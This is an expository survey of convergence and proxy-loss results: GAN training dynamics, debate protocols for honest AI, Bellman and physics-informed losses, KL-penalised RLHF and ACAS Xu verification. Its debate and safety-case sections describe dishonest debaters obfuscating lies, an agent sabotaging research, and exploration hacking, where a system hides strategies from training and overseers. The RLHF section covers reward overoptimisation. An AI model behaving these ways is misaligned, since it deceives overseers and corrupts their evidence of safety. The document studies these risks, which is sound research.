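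L(θ, ψ) = −ln(1 + e^(−ψθ)) − ln 2

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. This game cannot meet the premises of the 2014 convergence result. When θ is not zero, the discriminator has no optimum, because a more extreme ψ always improves its score. The limiting value is the same for every nonzero θ, so it provides no direction for updating θ. The generator also puts all its samples at a single point, so it cannot shift probability gradually from θ to 0 by passing through a mixture with half the samples at each, as would be possible in the space of distributions.

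Close to the equilibrium, L is approximately ψθ/2 plus a constant, which is the game xy scaled by 1/2. Researchers test stability near an equilibrium by computing the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the two learners' updates. A negative real part means small deviations die out, a positive one means they grow, and an imaginary part means they rotate. The eigenvalues of the Dirac-GAN are ±i/2, with no real part, so the test is inconclusive. Mescheder and colleagues show directly that θ² + ψ² stays constant under infinitely small steps. Simultaneous steps of any fixed size increase it.

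The circling happens because the discriminator's slope is steepest just when the generator reaches 0. The generator therefore overshoots, the slope slowly reverses, and the generator overshoots again from the other side. Taking several discriminator steps per generator step does not stop the circling. In simulations of alternating training, the parameters kept cycling.

A gradient penalty does cure it near the equilibrium. Subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective discourages steep slopes and changes the eigenvalues to

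−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

For every γ > 0, both eigenvalues have negative real parts, so small deviations die out if the steps are small enough. At γ = 1, both eigenvalues equal −1/2 and the rotation disappears. At γ = 10, one eigenvalue is about −0.025, so the slowest deviations take about 20 times as long to fade as at γ = 1.

For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues analyze two such penalties, R1 and R2. R1 penalizes the discriminator's slope at real samples, and R2 penalizes its slope at generated ones. They prove that training with either penalty converges at a linear rate if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. The proof assumes small steps, a generator that can reproduce the data distribution exactly, and a discriminator that can detect any small departure from that distribution. The theorem establishes local stability, and they state explicitly that they do not show global convergence.

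A method can fail to converge on the Dirac-GAN and still work in practice. WGAN-GP, a popular variant with a different gradient penalty, does not converge there either, but Mescheder and colleagues note that others had used it successfully. This may be partly because the Dirac-GAN puts all its data at a single point. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that training is locally stable without any penalty when the data and generator distributions have densities, under further conditions. Natural images may not have a density, since they seem to occupy a thin subset of all possible pixel combinations.

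### Close to the equilibrium and far from it

A local theorem covers only starting points within some distance of an equilibrium, and that distance is usually unknown. This mattered for R3GAN, an image generator described in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025). R3GAN uses a "relativistic" discriminator, an idea from *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018). This discriminator judges whether a real sample looks more realistic than a generated one, instead of judging each alone.

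On the Dirac-GAN, the relativistic loss differs from the ordinary one only by a constant, so training without a penalty circles in the same way. Huang and colleagues prove that adding R1 or R2 makes training locally convergent, under assumptions close to those of the 2018 theorem. (Their formula for the Dirac-GAN's eigenvalues omits a square, but the conclusion still holds.)

They then trained small networks on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common types of image. With R1 alone, training diverged early, and no γ between 0.1 and 100 stabilized it. With both penalties, training was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 types. Training with the ordinary GAN loss and both penalties was also stable, but the generator produced only 693 types.

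The local theorem applies with R1 alone and extends easily to both penalties together, so it does not explain why some runs failed and others succeeded. Huang and colleagues suggest that the starting point explains the difference. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so a penalty on the slope at real images hardly affects the slope at generated ones, which is where the gradient exploded.

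Huang and colleagues also cite a result by Sun, Fang and Schwing, which shows that the relativistic loss has no bad basins and that there is a path to the right generator along which the loss never rises. As with single losses, gradient descent may not find such a path, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge this. The evidence that R3GAN trains well comes from experiments. On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, it scored 2.75 on FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

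Some recent proofs still concern only local stability. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) shows that, on the Dirac-GAN, pulling the generator toward a running average of its past parameters with any positive strength gives all eigenvalues negative real parts. The averaging damps the rotation without a penalty on the discriminator.

Other results cover the whole course of training, but under strong assumptions. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) bounds the number of steps for a method that directly updates the map from inputs to generated samples. Like the 2014 result, the bound does not cover updates to a generator's parameters. It also assumes that every iterate stays in a "good subset" where the required conditions hold.

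*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) comes closer to network training. It studies games whose structure is simple in terms of the networks' outputs but not their parameters. It proves that alternating gradient steps bring the Nash gap close to zero if the networks are very wide and start from suitable parameters. The required width grows like n³/d, multiplied by further factors, where n is the number of training samples and d is the size of each input. For the CIFAR-10 training set, n³/d alone is about 40 billion neurons.

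### Debate and obfuscated arguments

The same questions arise for AI safety via debate, a game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train honest systems. Two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for a human to judge directly. They break the dispute into smaller claims until a human can settle one of them, and the training reward depends on that judgement. For example, one system might write a large program and the other might claim that it contains a bug. The argument could narrow to what one library function returns, which a person can look up.

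If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, debate with cross-examination lets a polynomial-time judge answer any question in NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. This theorem does not show that real systems can play optimally or that training would teach them to.

When debaters have limited computing power, honesty may not even be a winning strategy. This is because of the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020 after it had appeared in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. A fast test shows both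 debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one of the interval claims is false. But to identify a false one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. If it instead picks one of q intervals at random in each of d rounds, it may catch the lie only about once in q^d debates, or once in a million with ten intervals and six rounds.

### The prover-estimator protocol

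Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last round. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if its label was correct.

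Suppose that one of q subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator assigns each subclaim a 1/q probability of being false. Most of the subclaims the prover could choose are true, so the estimator is off by only 1/q on them, and the prover receives little reward.

The protocol's main theorem has two parts. An honest prover can get an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does, where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. For every prover, there is also an estimator of limited size that limits the prover's average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error η.

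The first part of the theorem requires that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. The protocol can reject a correct argument if every workable way of breaking it into subclaims is too unstable. Instability does not help a false argument, because the second part does not require stability.

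In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds, the prover therefore answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, for a chosen tolerance ε. The result describes these equilibria but gives no procedure for reaching one.

The estimator can also be very large. The proof's bound on its size is proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. With three subclaims per round, five rounds, ρ = 1.5 and ε = 0.05, correct answers are guaranteed more than 75 percent of the time, and the bound is about two billion times n, before multiplying by the constant of proportionality.

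The proof constructs the estimator with online gradient descent and uses a regret bound to limit the number of steps. Each step needs the true answers, which take exponential computing power to find, so, as the paper says, nobody can run this construction. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that ordinary training finds one. The paper leaves finding one to training methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria.

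The paper recommends several estimator updates for every prover update, so that the prover always faces a nearly optimal opponent. The same approach did not stop the cycling on the Dirac-GAN. Debate is a different game and may not cycle, but convergence would still need to be proved. The paper also suggests judging training by the prover's average payoff. That works only if the estimator is close to its best response, since a badly trained estimator would let a dishonest prover score well.

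Like Adam's convergence theorem, the main theorem was wrong in its first form. The error was in the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each subclaim separately. Three of the current authors found and corrected it.

### What the debate safety case assumes about training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. They had the prover-estimator protocol in mind, but it had not yet been published.

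The sketch depends on four claims: training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, the agent makes few mistakes at such an equilibrium, further training during use keeps the error rate low, and a few errors cannot cause a disaster in this setting. Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about training into three parts and say what evidence they have for each:

- An equilibrium exists that systems with realistic computing power can play. A mathematical proof would support this.
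- Training has settled at a local equilibrium. The evidence would be that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable.
- That local equilibrium is approximately a global one. Here the evidence is weak or missing.

For the last part, they cite as support that equilibria are quick to compute in small games, whose strategies fit in a table. They acknowledge that debate between large networks is not such a game, and that stochastic gradient descent may not find the equilibrium in a realistic time. They also have no good evidence that training would avoid a bad local minimum.

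Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, where a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from humans. Training would then appear to have settled, although better strategies remained untried. They call their view that this is the main danger "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for its evidence blank. Their sketch needs guarantees that the system has not passed up large rewards this way, and they call the lack of such guarantees a major gap. They conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of AI safety cases, lists the sketch among alignment work that has not had formal peer review.

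One of their proposed checks is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward barely falls, they would count that as evidence against exploration hacking. The check estimates only a lower bound on the estimator's share of the Nash gap, because extra training may not find the best response. A small drop is therefore reassuring only if we have independent reason to think the extra training would have found a better strategy if one existed.

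## Small losses with wrong solutions

In a GAN or a debate, a loss value is hard to interpret because it depends on how good the opponent is. A loss with only one learner can also be misleading, even when it is very small. Designers often cannot compute the error they care about without knowing the right answer, so they train on a surrogate loss instead. They usually justify the surrogate by proving that it is zero only at the right answer.

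Training rarely reaches a loss of exactly zero, and a proof that the loss is zero only at the right answer doesn't show that a small positive loss means a nearly right answer. For example, L(w) = w²/(1 + w⁴) is nonnegative and is zero only at the right answer, w = 0. But the loss is about 0.000001 both at w = 0.001, which is close to the right answer, and at w = 1,000, which is far from it.

To rule this out, a proof needs a stability bound:

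error ≤ C · L^p

Here p is a positive power and C is a constant that does not depend on the solution. Under the PL inequality, a small gradient implies a small loss, and under a stability bound, a small loss implies a small error. The size of C also matters. If p is 1/2 and C is a million, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only when the loss is below 10⁻¹⁶.

### The Bellman error

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

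Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the reward for this step and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The Bellman error ε is the left side minus the right side. Researchers can compute it without knowing the true values, and it is zero for every state and action only if Q is correct everywhere.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed that the size of the Bellman error is nevertheless a poor guide to accuracy. Let Δ be the value error, the estimated value minus the true one. Subtracting the Bellman equation for the true values gives

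ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ · average of Δ(s′, a′)

so errors in the same direction at successive steps largely cancel.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and a single state always leads back to itself. If its estimated value is 100 too high, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. If instead two states always lead to each other, with value errors of +100 and −100, the Bellman error is 100 + 99 = 199 in the first state and −199 in the second. Every estimate is wrong by 100 in both examples, but the squared Bellman error is almost 40,000 times larger with two states.

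A stability bound does exist here. Applying the identity repeatedly gives Δ as the current Bellman error plus the discounted Bellman errors of all later steps, so

max |ε| / (1 + γ) ≤ max |Δ| ≤ max |ε| / (1 − γ)

The alternating states reach the lower limit and the loop reaches the upper one. With γ = 0.99, a maximum Bellman error of 1 is compatible with a maximum value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The bound still guarantees that if the Bellman error is at most 0.01 everywhere, every value is within 1 of the truth. But if two estimates have different Bellman errors, the one with the smaller error may be less accurate.

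### Bellman errors on incomplete data

The bound also requires a small Bellman error in every state the policy can reach, but a dataset usually covers only some of those states. In an example from Fujimoto and colleagues, all rewards are zero, so all true values are zero. The dataset contains one step, from state 0 to state 1, and nothing about what happens after state 1. With γ = 0.99, estimates of 99 for state 0 and 100 for state 1 satisfy the Bellman equation on this dataset, as does any other pair of numbers in the same ratio. The value error can therefore be any size while the loss is exactly zero, so no stability bound can hold on such data.

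To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers estimated the value of an expert policy for each of five simulated robots. Some datasets came from the expert, and others came from noisier versions of it, which took a random action with a probability of 0.1 to 0.5 and added random noise to their actions. The simulator and the policy are deterministic, so the researchers could compute Bellman errors exactly.

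They compared two training methods. Bellman residual minimization (BRM) minimizes the squared Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) computes the right side of the Bellman equation with a frozen copy of the value network, trains the network to match it, and then updates the copy. The results for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, include the mean squared Bellman error and the average value error as a share of the average true value:

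| Data | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 0.96 | 3% | 38.96 | 3% |
| Noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 36% | 1,375.71 | 13% |
| Noise 0.3 | 0.34 | 49% | 1,219.08 | 18% |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144.04 | 25% |

As the noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.5, BRM's Bellman error fell by a factor of 22 while its value error rose from 36 to 50 percent. FQE had the lower value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots, although its Bellman error was often hundreds or thousands of times larger. For a humanoid robot at noise level 0.1, BRM had a Bellman error of 0.53 and a value error of 69 percent, while FQE had a Bellman error of 137.83 and a value error of 3 percent.

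BRM can lower its loss by changing the values on both sides of the Bellman equation, including the values of actions missing from the dataset. FQE holds the right side fixed while fitting the left, so it depends on the network generalizing reasonably to those actions. Fujimoto and colleagues found that FQE's loss tracks the value error no more closely than the Bellman error does.

BRM worked fairly well on the expert's own data. Among value functions trained by the same method, a lower Bellman error went with a lower value error. This agrees with the stability bound, which also holds for averages over the states that the policy visits. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) describes a similar finding from earlier work on choosing policies, where the Bellman error was a poor proxy unless the data matched the states and actions of the best policy.

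*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains another difficulty, the double-sampling problem, which arises when transitions are random. The Bellman error contains an average over possible next states, but a dataset often records only one next state for each step. Squaring the difference at each step therefore adds the variance of the Bellman equation's right side to the loss. This variance depends on Q, so training can reduce the loss by making the values of possible next states more alike.

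For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent goes from a start state to state A or state B, and the run then ends with a reward of 1 from A or −1 from B. The true values of the start state, A and B are 0, 1 and −1. With γ = 0.99, these values give squared differences that total 0.98 per run. Changing the values of A and B to 0.505 and −0.505 lowers the total to 0.495, the minimum, so even with unlimited data, minimizing the loss would give A and B values about half as large as the true ones. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) notes more generally that minimizing this loss need not select the true value function even if it is one of the candidates.

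Estimating each candidate's average with a separate regression avoids the problem. Fixing the right side, as in FQE, also avoids it, because the variance is then the same whatever the network outputs. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) accordingly describes single recorded outcomes as reliable for training when the right side is fixed.

### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation. The network outputs a quantity such as temperature at each point, and the loss measures how much this output violates the equation and the conditions at the boundary. If the equation has only one solution under those conditions, these violations, called residuals, are zero everywhere only for that solution.

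Lee (2026), in *When and why can integral constraints improve the accuracy*, begins with an equation that can describe the temperature u along a rod:

−u″ + εu = f, with u′ = 0 at both ends

The rod lies between 0 and 1, f is the heating at each point, the ends are insulated, and ε sets how fast the rod loses heat to its surroundings. The training loss is the mean squared residual. If the network's solution is too hot by the same amount c everywhere, its second derivative is still correct. Only the heat-loss term is wrong, by εc, so the training loss is ε²c². With ε = 0.001, a solution that is one degree too hot everywhere has a training loss of 0.000001.

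Among errors with the same mean square, a constant shift gives the smallest loss. Any error that meets the boundary conditions is a sum of waves cos(nπx), and the equation multiplies the nth wave by n²π² + ε. This factor is smallest for n = 0, the constant shift, where it equals ε. The mean squared error is therefore at most ε⁻² times the loss, and ε⁻² is the smallest factor for which this bound holds.

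Lee fixes this by adding a term to the loss. In a steady state, the heat entering the rod equals the heat leaving it, so the average temperature must be the average of f divided by ε. The new term is the squared violation of this condition. With it, a constant shift c increases the loss by at least c² for every ε, and the stability constant becomes 1. The condition follows from the original equation, so the term adds no information about the true solution, but it makes the loss more sensitive to one kind of error. When ε is close to 1, the original loss is already sensitive to the shift, and the extra term made little difference in Lee's experiments.

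A stability constant can be far larger than ε⁻². Lee also studies the Burgers equation, a simple model of a shock wave, where ε is the viscosity. Moving the shock sideways produces a large error but hardly changes the residual. The best constant for the squared error is proportional to ε · e^(2/ε), which is about 50 million for ε = 0.1 and about 10¹⁶ for ε = 0.05.

Simulating a longer period can have a similar effect. *Mathematical Modeling of Cancer-Bacterial Therapy* (2026) proves that small residuals imply a small error in the solution to a model of tumours and bacteria, but the constant in the error bound contains the factor e^(Λτ), where τ is the length of time simulated and Λ is a growth rate from the proof. If Λτ is 30, the factor is about 10¹³. The theorem would still be correct, but no realistic training loss would be small enough to make the bound useful.

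This may explain a failure in battery modelling. Lee cites earlier work in which a network applied to a standard model of lithium-ion batteries reached a small loss but made inaccurate predictions. Adding conservation laws to the loss improved the predictions. One of the battery model's equations closely resembles the rod equation, and Lee's argument extends to that battery equation if the electrochemical reaction rate satisfies certain bounds.

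### When no constant exists

For some equations and losses, no constant C is large enough. *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations, the continuous-time counterparts of the Bellman equation. Their solution gives the lowest expected cost a controller can achieve from each state at each time.

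The result depends on how the loss combines residuals from different points. The L^p norm raises the size of each residual to the power p, integrates over all points, and takes the pth root. The usual squared loss corresponds to p = 2. As p increases, the largest residuals matter more, and the L^∞ norm is the size of the largest residual.

Wang and colleagues prove that for some equations of this type with n state variables, and for any p up to n/4, a function can have an arbitrarily small L^p residual and still be arbitrarily far from the solution, even if it satisfies the condition at the final time exactly. For the squared loss (p = 2), the result applies to equations with eight or more state variables.

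The paper also proves that a stability bound holds when p is large enough. If the control cost is quadratic, p must be at least n/2, which is 50 for a problem with 100 variables, and the residual at the final time must satisfy a separate condition. The L^∞ norm meets these requirements.

The difference between the norms is greatest in high dimensions, where a region can be wide in every direction and still fill only a tiny fraction of the domain's volume. In 100 dimensions, halving the sides of a cube leaves less than 10⁻³⁰ of its volume. If the residual were a million throughout the smaller cube and zero in the rest of the larger one, the mean squared residual would be below 10⁻¹⁸, but the L^∞ norm would be a million.

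To reduce the largest residual, Wang and colleagues repeatedly search for points where the network violates the equation most and train it on them. They tested this on a control problem with a known solution. With 100 variables, the average relative error fell from 3.47 percent with the squared loss to 0.27 percent, and with 250 variables it fell from 6.74 to 0.95 percent. The solution's gradient, which determines the control, also became more accurate.

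Minimizing the L^p loss directly gave much worse results. With 100 variables, the error was 2.42 percent for p = 4, 53.55 percent for p = 8 and 113.24 percent for p = 16. A stability bound applies only once the loss is small, and these losses were too hard to minimize. The theorem doesn't fully cover the successful method either, because the method's search may miss the point with the largest residual. The negative theorem describes a worst case. The squared loss can be small even when the solution is arbitrarily wrong, but in these experiments training with it ended within a few percent of the right solution.

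Later papers build the stability bound into the choice of loss. *The Coercivity Gap in Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) stresses that the residual must be measured in a norm that controls the error, and that even then a good solution does not imply that the network's parameters stay bounded. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) gives an example with materials whose properties jump at an interface. The usual residual checks the equation only at points inside each material, so it can be zero for a solution that violates the interface conditions. Rewriting the problem as a system of first-order equations gives a loss that bounds the error. For nonlinear problems, this guarantee holds only near the chosen solution and under a stability assumption. In one of the paper's applications, the stretching of rubber-like materials, the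 only evidence for this assumption is numerical.

Most training also checks the residual at only a finite number of points, which causes the same problem that missing data caused for the Bellman error. *Astral* (2024) gives the example of the equation u″ = 0 between −1 and 1, with u zero at both ends, where the only solution is u = 0. The tent-shaped function α(1 − |x|) has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its peak, so its loss is zero unless one of the points lies exactly at x = 0. The height α can take any value, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

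### Rewards under a KL penalty

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce outputs with high predicted rewards. The predicted reward U is a proxy for an output's true usefulness V, and the reward model's error is X = U − V.

To keep the language model away from outputs where the error may be large, developers subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model P and the original model Q:

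KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over all outputs x. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical. A small value might therefore seem to guarantee that the new model behaves almost like the old one. For bounded rewards it does guarantee that the average reward is similar. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the two averages differ by at most the range of possible rewards times √(KL/2). The range acts as the constant in a stability bound, and if the rewards have no limit, neither does the constant.

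Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show what can then go wrong. Suppose that the original model produces a certain output with probability 10⁻⁹, and the new model produces it with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻⁹) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.013 nats

If the reward model gives this output a score of one million, the average proxy reward rises by 1,000. Users see almost no improvement, because 999 of every 1,000 outputs come from the same distribution as before. If the output is harmful, with a true usefulness of minus one million, the average usefulness falls by 1,000 with the same KL divergence of 0.013 nats.

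The general theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite average, a new policy can have both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof raises the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, which raises the average by roughly c or more.

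The KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by making very high rewards more likely depends on the tail of the reward distribution. Raising the probability of a reward above t to 1/t makes those rewards contribute at least 1 to the average. If the original probability is 1/t³, this takes a KL divergence of about 0.013 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.00003 nats for t = 1,000,000. If the original probability is e^(−t), which is a light tail, it takes about 1 nat for t = 1,000, and a higher t doesn't reduce that. With light tails, a small KL divergence therefore limits how far the average can move.

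The penalty can also steer training toward better outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that if usefulness and error are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average usefulness grows without bound as β goes to zero. For example, suppose usefulness and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are 1 and 4. The optimal policy reweights each output's probability in proportion to e^(U/β), where U is the sum of usefulness and error. With β = 0.5, this raises average usefulness by 2 and average error by 8, at a KL divergence of 10 nats. Only a fifth of the apparent gain is real, but that share stays the same as β shrinks.

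Independence between error and usefulness is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. In one of their examples, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of usefulness. Usefulness has a standard normal distribution, and the error has variance 4 when usefulness is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting outputs with extremely high proxy rewards then mostly selects mediocre outputs with large errors. They state that the average usefulness of the selected outputs approaches 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because the more useful of the mediocre outputs need a slightly smaller error to reach the same proxy reward. In either case, usefulness stops improving.

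Their experiments give some reassurance about the tails. The reward distributions of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences to which the larger model gave very high rewards. The best sequence scored only about 2 points above the average output and was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would take about 13 nats. But they could not search all sequences, and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors.

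Gao and colleagues had earlier found that true performance falls when training optimizes a proxy reward too far. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and usefulness are dependent, since their theorem would otherwise rule it out. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training from human feedback has worked. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can make the reward less accurate. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid very large losses.

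Checking the reward model more carefully helps only if the check covers the outputs that training will favour. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret (how far the policy's true reward falls short of the best possible). But they show that a reward model with a low error on its data can still lead to a policy with high regret, mainly because training the policy changes which outputs are common.

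For example, suppose a reward model is exact except that it overrates one output by 100, and this output has a probability of one in a million in the test data. The average error is only 0.0001, but a policy that maximizes the reward may choose this output every time. An average error below 10⁻⁸ would rule out such a large error, since the error on this output could then be at most 0.01. The stability constant here is one million, the reciprocal of the output's probability.

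### Good losses for every layer

When each layer of a network has its own loss, training can also make every loss small without making the network's output accurate. For example, a network might multiply its input by a and then by b, where the input is 1 and the correct output is 4. If the first layer's loss is (a − 1)² and the second's is (b − 1)², both satisfy the PL inequality and gradient descent quickly brings them to zero. The network then outputs 1, so its squared error is 9.

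The Forward-Forward algorithm trains networks layer by layer in this way, although with more sensible losses. Ordinary training uses backpropagation, which computes how every layer affects one final loss. In Forward-Forward, each layer instead computes a "goodness" score from its own output and is trained to make that score high for positive examples, such as an image with the right label, and low for negative ones, such as an image with a wrong label. This saves memory because the outputs of all layers don't have to be stored for a backward pass.

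Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) prove in *The Price of Locality* that each layer's loss satisfies a PL inequality near its starting weights, so gradient descent on that layer converges at a linear rate if the other layers stay fixed. The minimum in this inequality is the lowest loss near the starting weights, which may be higher than the lowest loss anywhere. The proof requires that the gradients of the goodness score on different training examples be sufficiently independent, and that the weights stay close to where they started. Wu and colleagues say these conditions are most plausible for very wide networks, but do not show that the conditions persist through long training.

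In practice, all layers train at once, so each layer's inputs keep changing as the earlier layers learn. Wu and colleagues prove that in this case the average gap to the layers' minimum losses shrinks at a linear rate, but only down to a remaining error. Their upper bound on this error grows exponentially with the layers' sensitivity to their inputs. An upper bound does not prove that training stalls, but in a toy model with 2 to 16 layers, the gap fell quickly for about 1,000 steps and then leveled off at a value that depended on the number of layers.

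Even if every layer were optimized perfectly, the network as a whole might still perform poorly. On CIFAR-10, image networks reached about 95 percent accuracy with backpropagation, compared with 31 to 42 percent for Forward-Forward methods based on goodness scores. Wu and colleagues also found a large gap for language models, measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word. With 7 million parameters, perplexity was 138 with backpropagation and 516 with Forward-Forward training. With 124 million parameters, it was 28 and 258, respectively.

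One experiment tested whether the separation between layers causes the problem by dividing a 12-layer image network into blocks and letting gradients pass between layers within each block. With 12 separate layers, accuracy was 53 percent and the final Forward-Forward loss was 1.10. With all layers in one block, accuracy was 79 percent and the loss was 0.96. Accuracy therefore rose by 26 percentage points while the loss fell by only 13 percent. Backpropagation with the ordinary classification loss reached 86 percent, so the choice of loss seems to matter even when gradients can reach every layer. These figures are averages over only three runs, and the one-block result varied by about 4 points between runs.

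## Properties of a network and safety of the system it controls

A network with sensible outputs can still steer a machine into danger, as in simulated encounters with ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft nearby. Bak and Tran (2022) describe its design in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Engineers first worked out the best advisory for every situation and stored the results in a table. The table was very large, so they compressed it by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks, each with six layers of 50 ReLU neurons.

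Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine options). The output is one of the same five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The system issues a new advisory every second.

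### One advisory and a whole encounter

The 45 networks became a standard test for neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove a property of a network for every input in some region. Most work on these verifiers concerns open-loop properties, which describe a single run of a network from input to output. Bak and Tran give the example of property φ3, which requires the network to command a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and moving toward the aircraft. The property comes from a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues on Reluplex, one of the first such verifiers.

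This is a sensible requirement, but it doesn't rule out a collision. A weak turn changes the heading by only 1.5 degrees before the next advisory, so the outcome of an encounter depends on dozens of advisories in a row. Each one changes the aircraft's position, and therefore the next input, and can also change which network runs next. A turn that is right on its own may come too late, or a later advisory may undo it.

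Closed-loop safety requires that no path lead from an allowed start to an unsafe state when the networks and the aircraft run together. In Bak and Tran's definition, a path starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's range. The path is unsafe if it ends in a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. They check the positions once a second.

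They also made several assumptions that made the system's task easier. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. Real encounters are harder, so a system that fails under these assumptions cannot be considered safe in general.

### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran search backwards from the collisions. They first divide all the unsafe states into cells, using a grid of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. This takes 4 cells for position, 11 for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. Multiplying by the five possible previous advisories, and by two for whether the vertical separation is already zero or still shrinking, gives 1,267,200 cells.

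For each cell, the program computes every state the aircraft could have been in one second before reaching it. This computation is exact because, at a constant turn rate, the motion over one second is an invertible linear map. The program then rounds these earlier states to the grid and runs the networks on each grid state. It keeps only those where a network gives the advisory that leads into the cell, and repeats the process from them. If no earlier states remain, the cell is unreachable. If the program reaches a state more than 60,760 feet out, it has found a path from an allowed start to a collision.

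The method only runs the network on a finite list of inputs and does not analyze its internals. It therefore works for networks of any size or design, as long as the controlled system has few enough state variables.

The proof that the search misses nothing traces a supposed collision path backward. The last state lies in one of the cells, since the cells cover all unsafe states. The aircraft could have reached it from the state before, where a network gave the advisory in question, so the search keeps that earlier state too. The same holds for each earlier state back to the start, so if the search finds no collision path, none exists.

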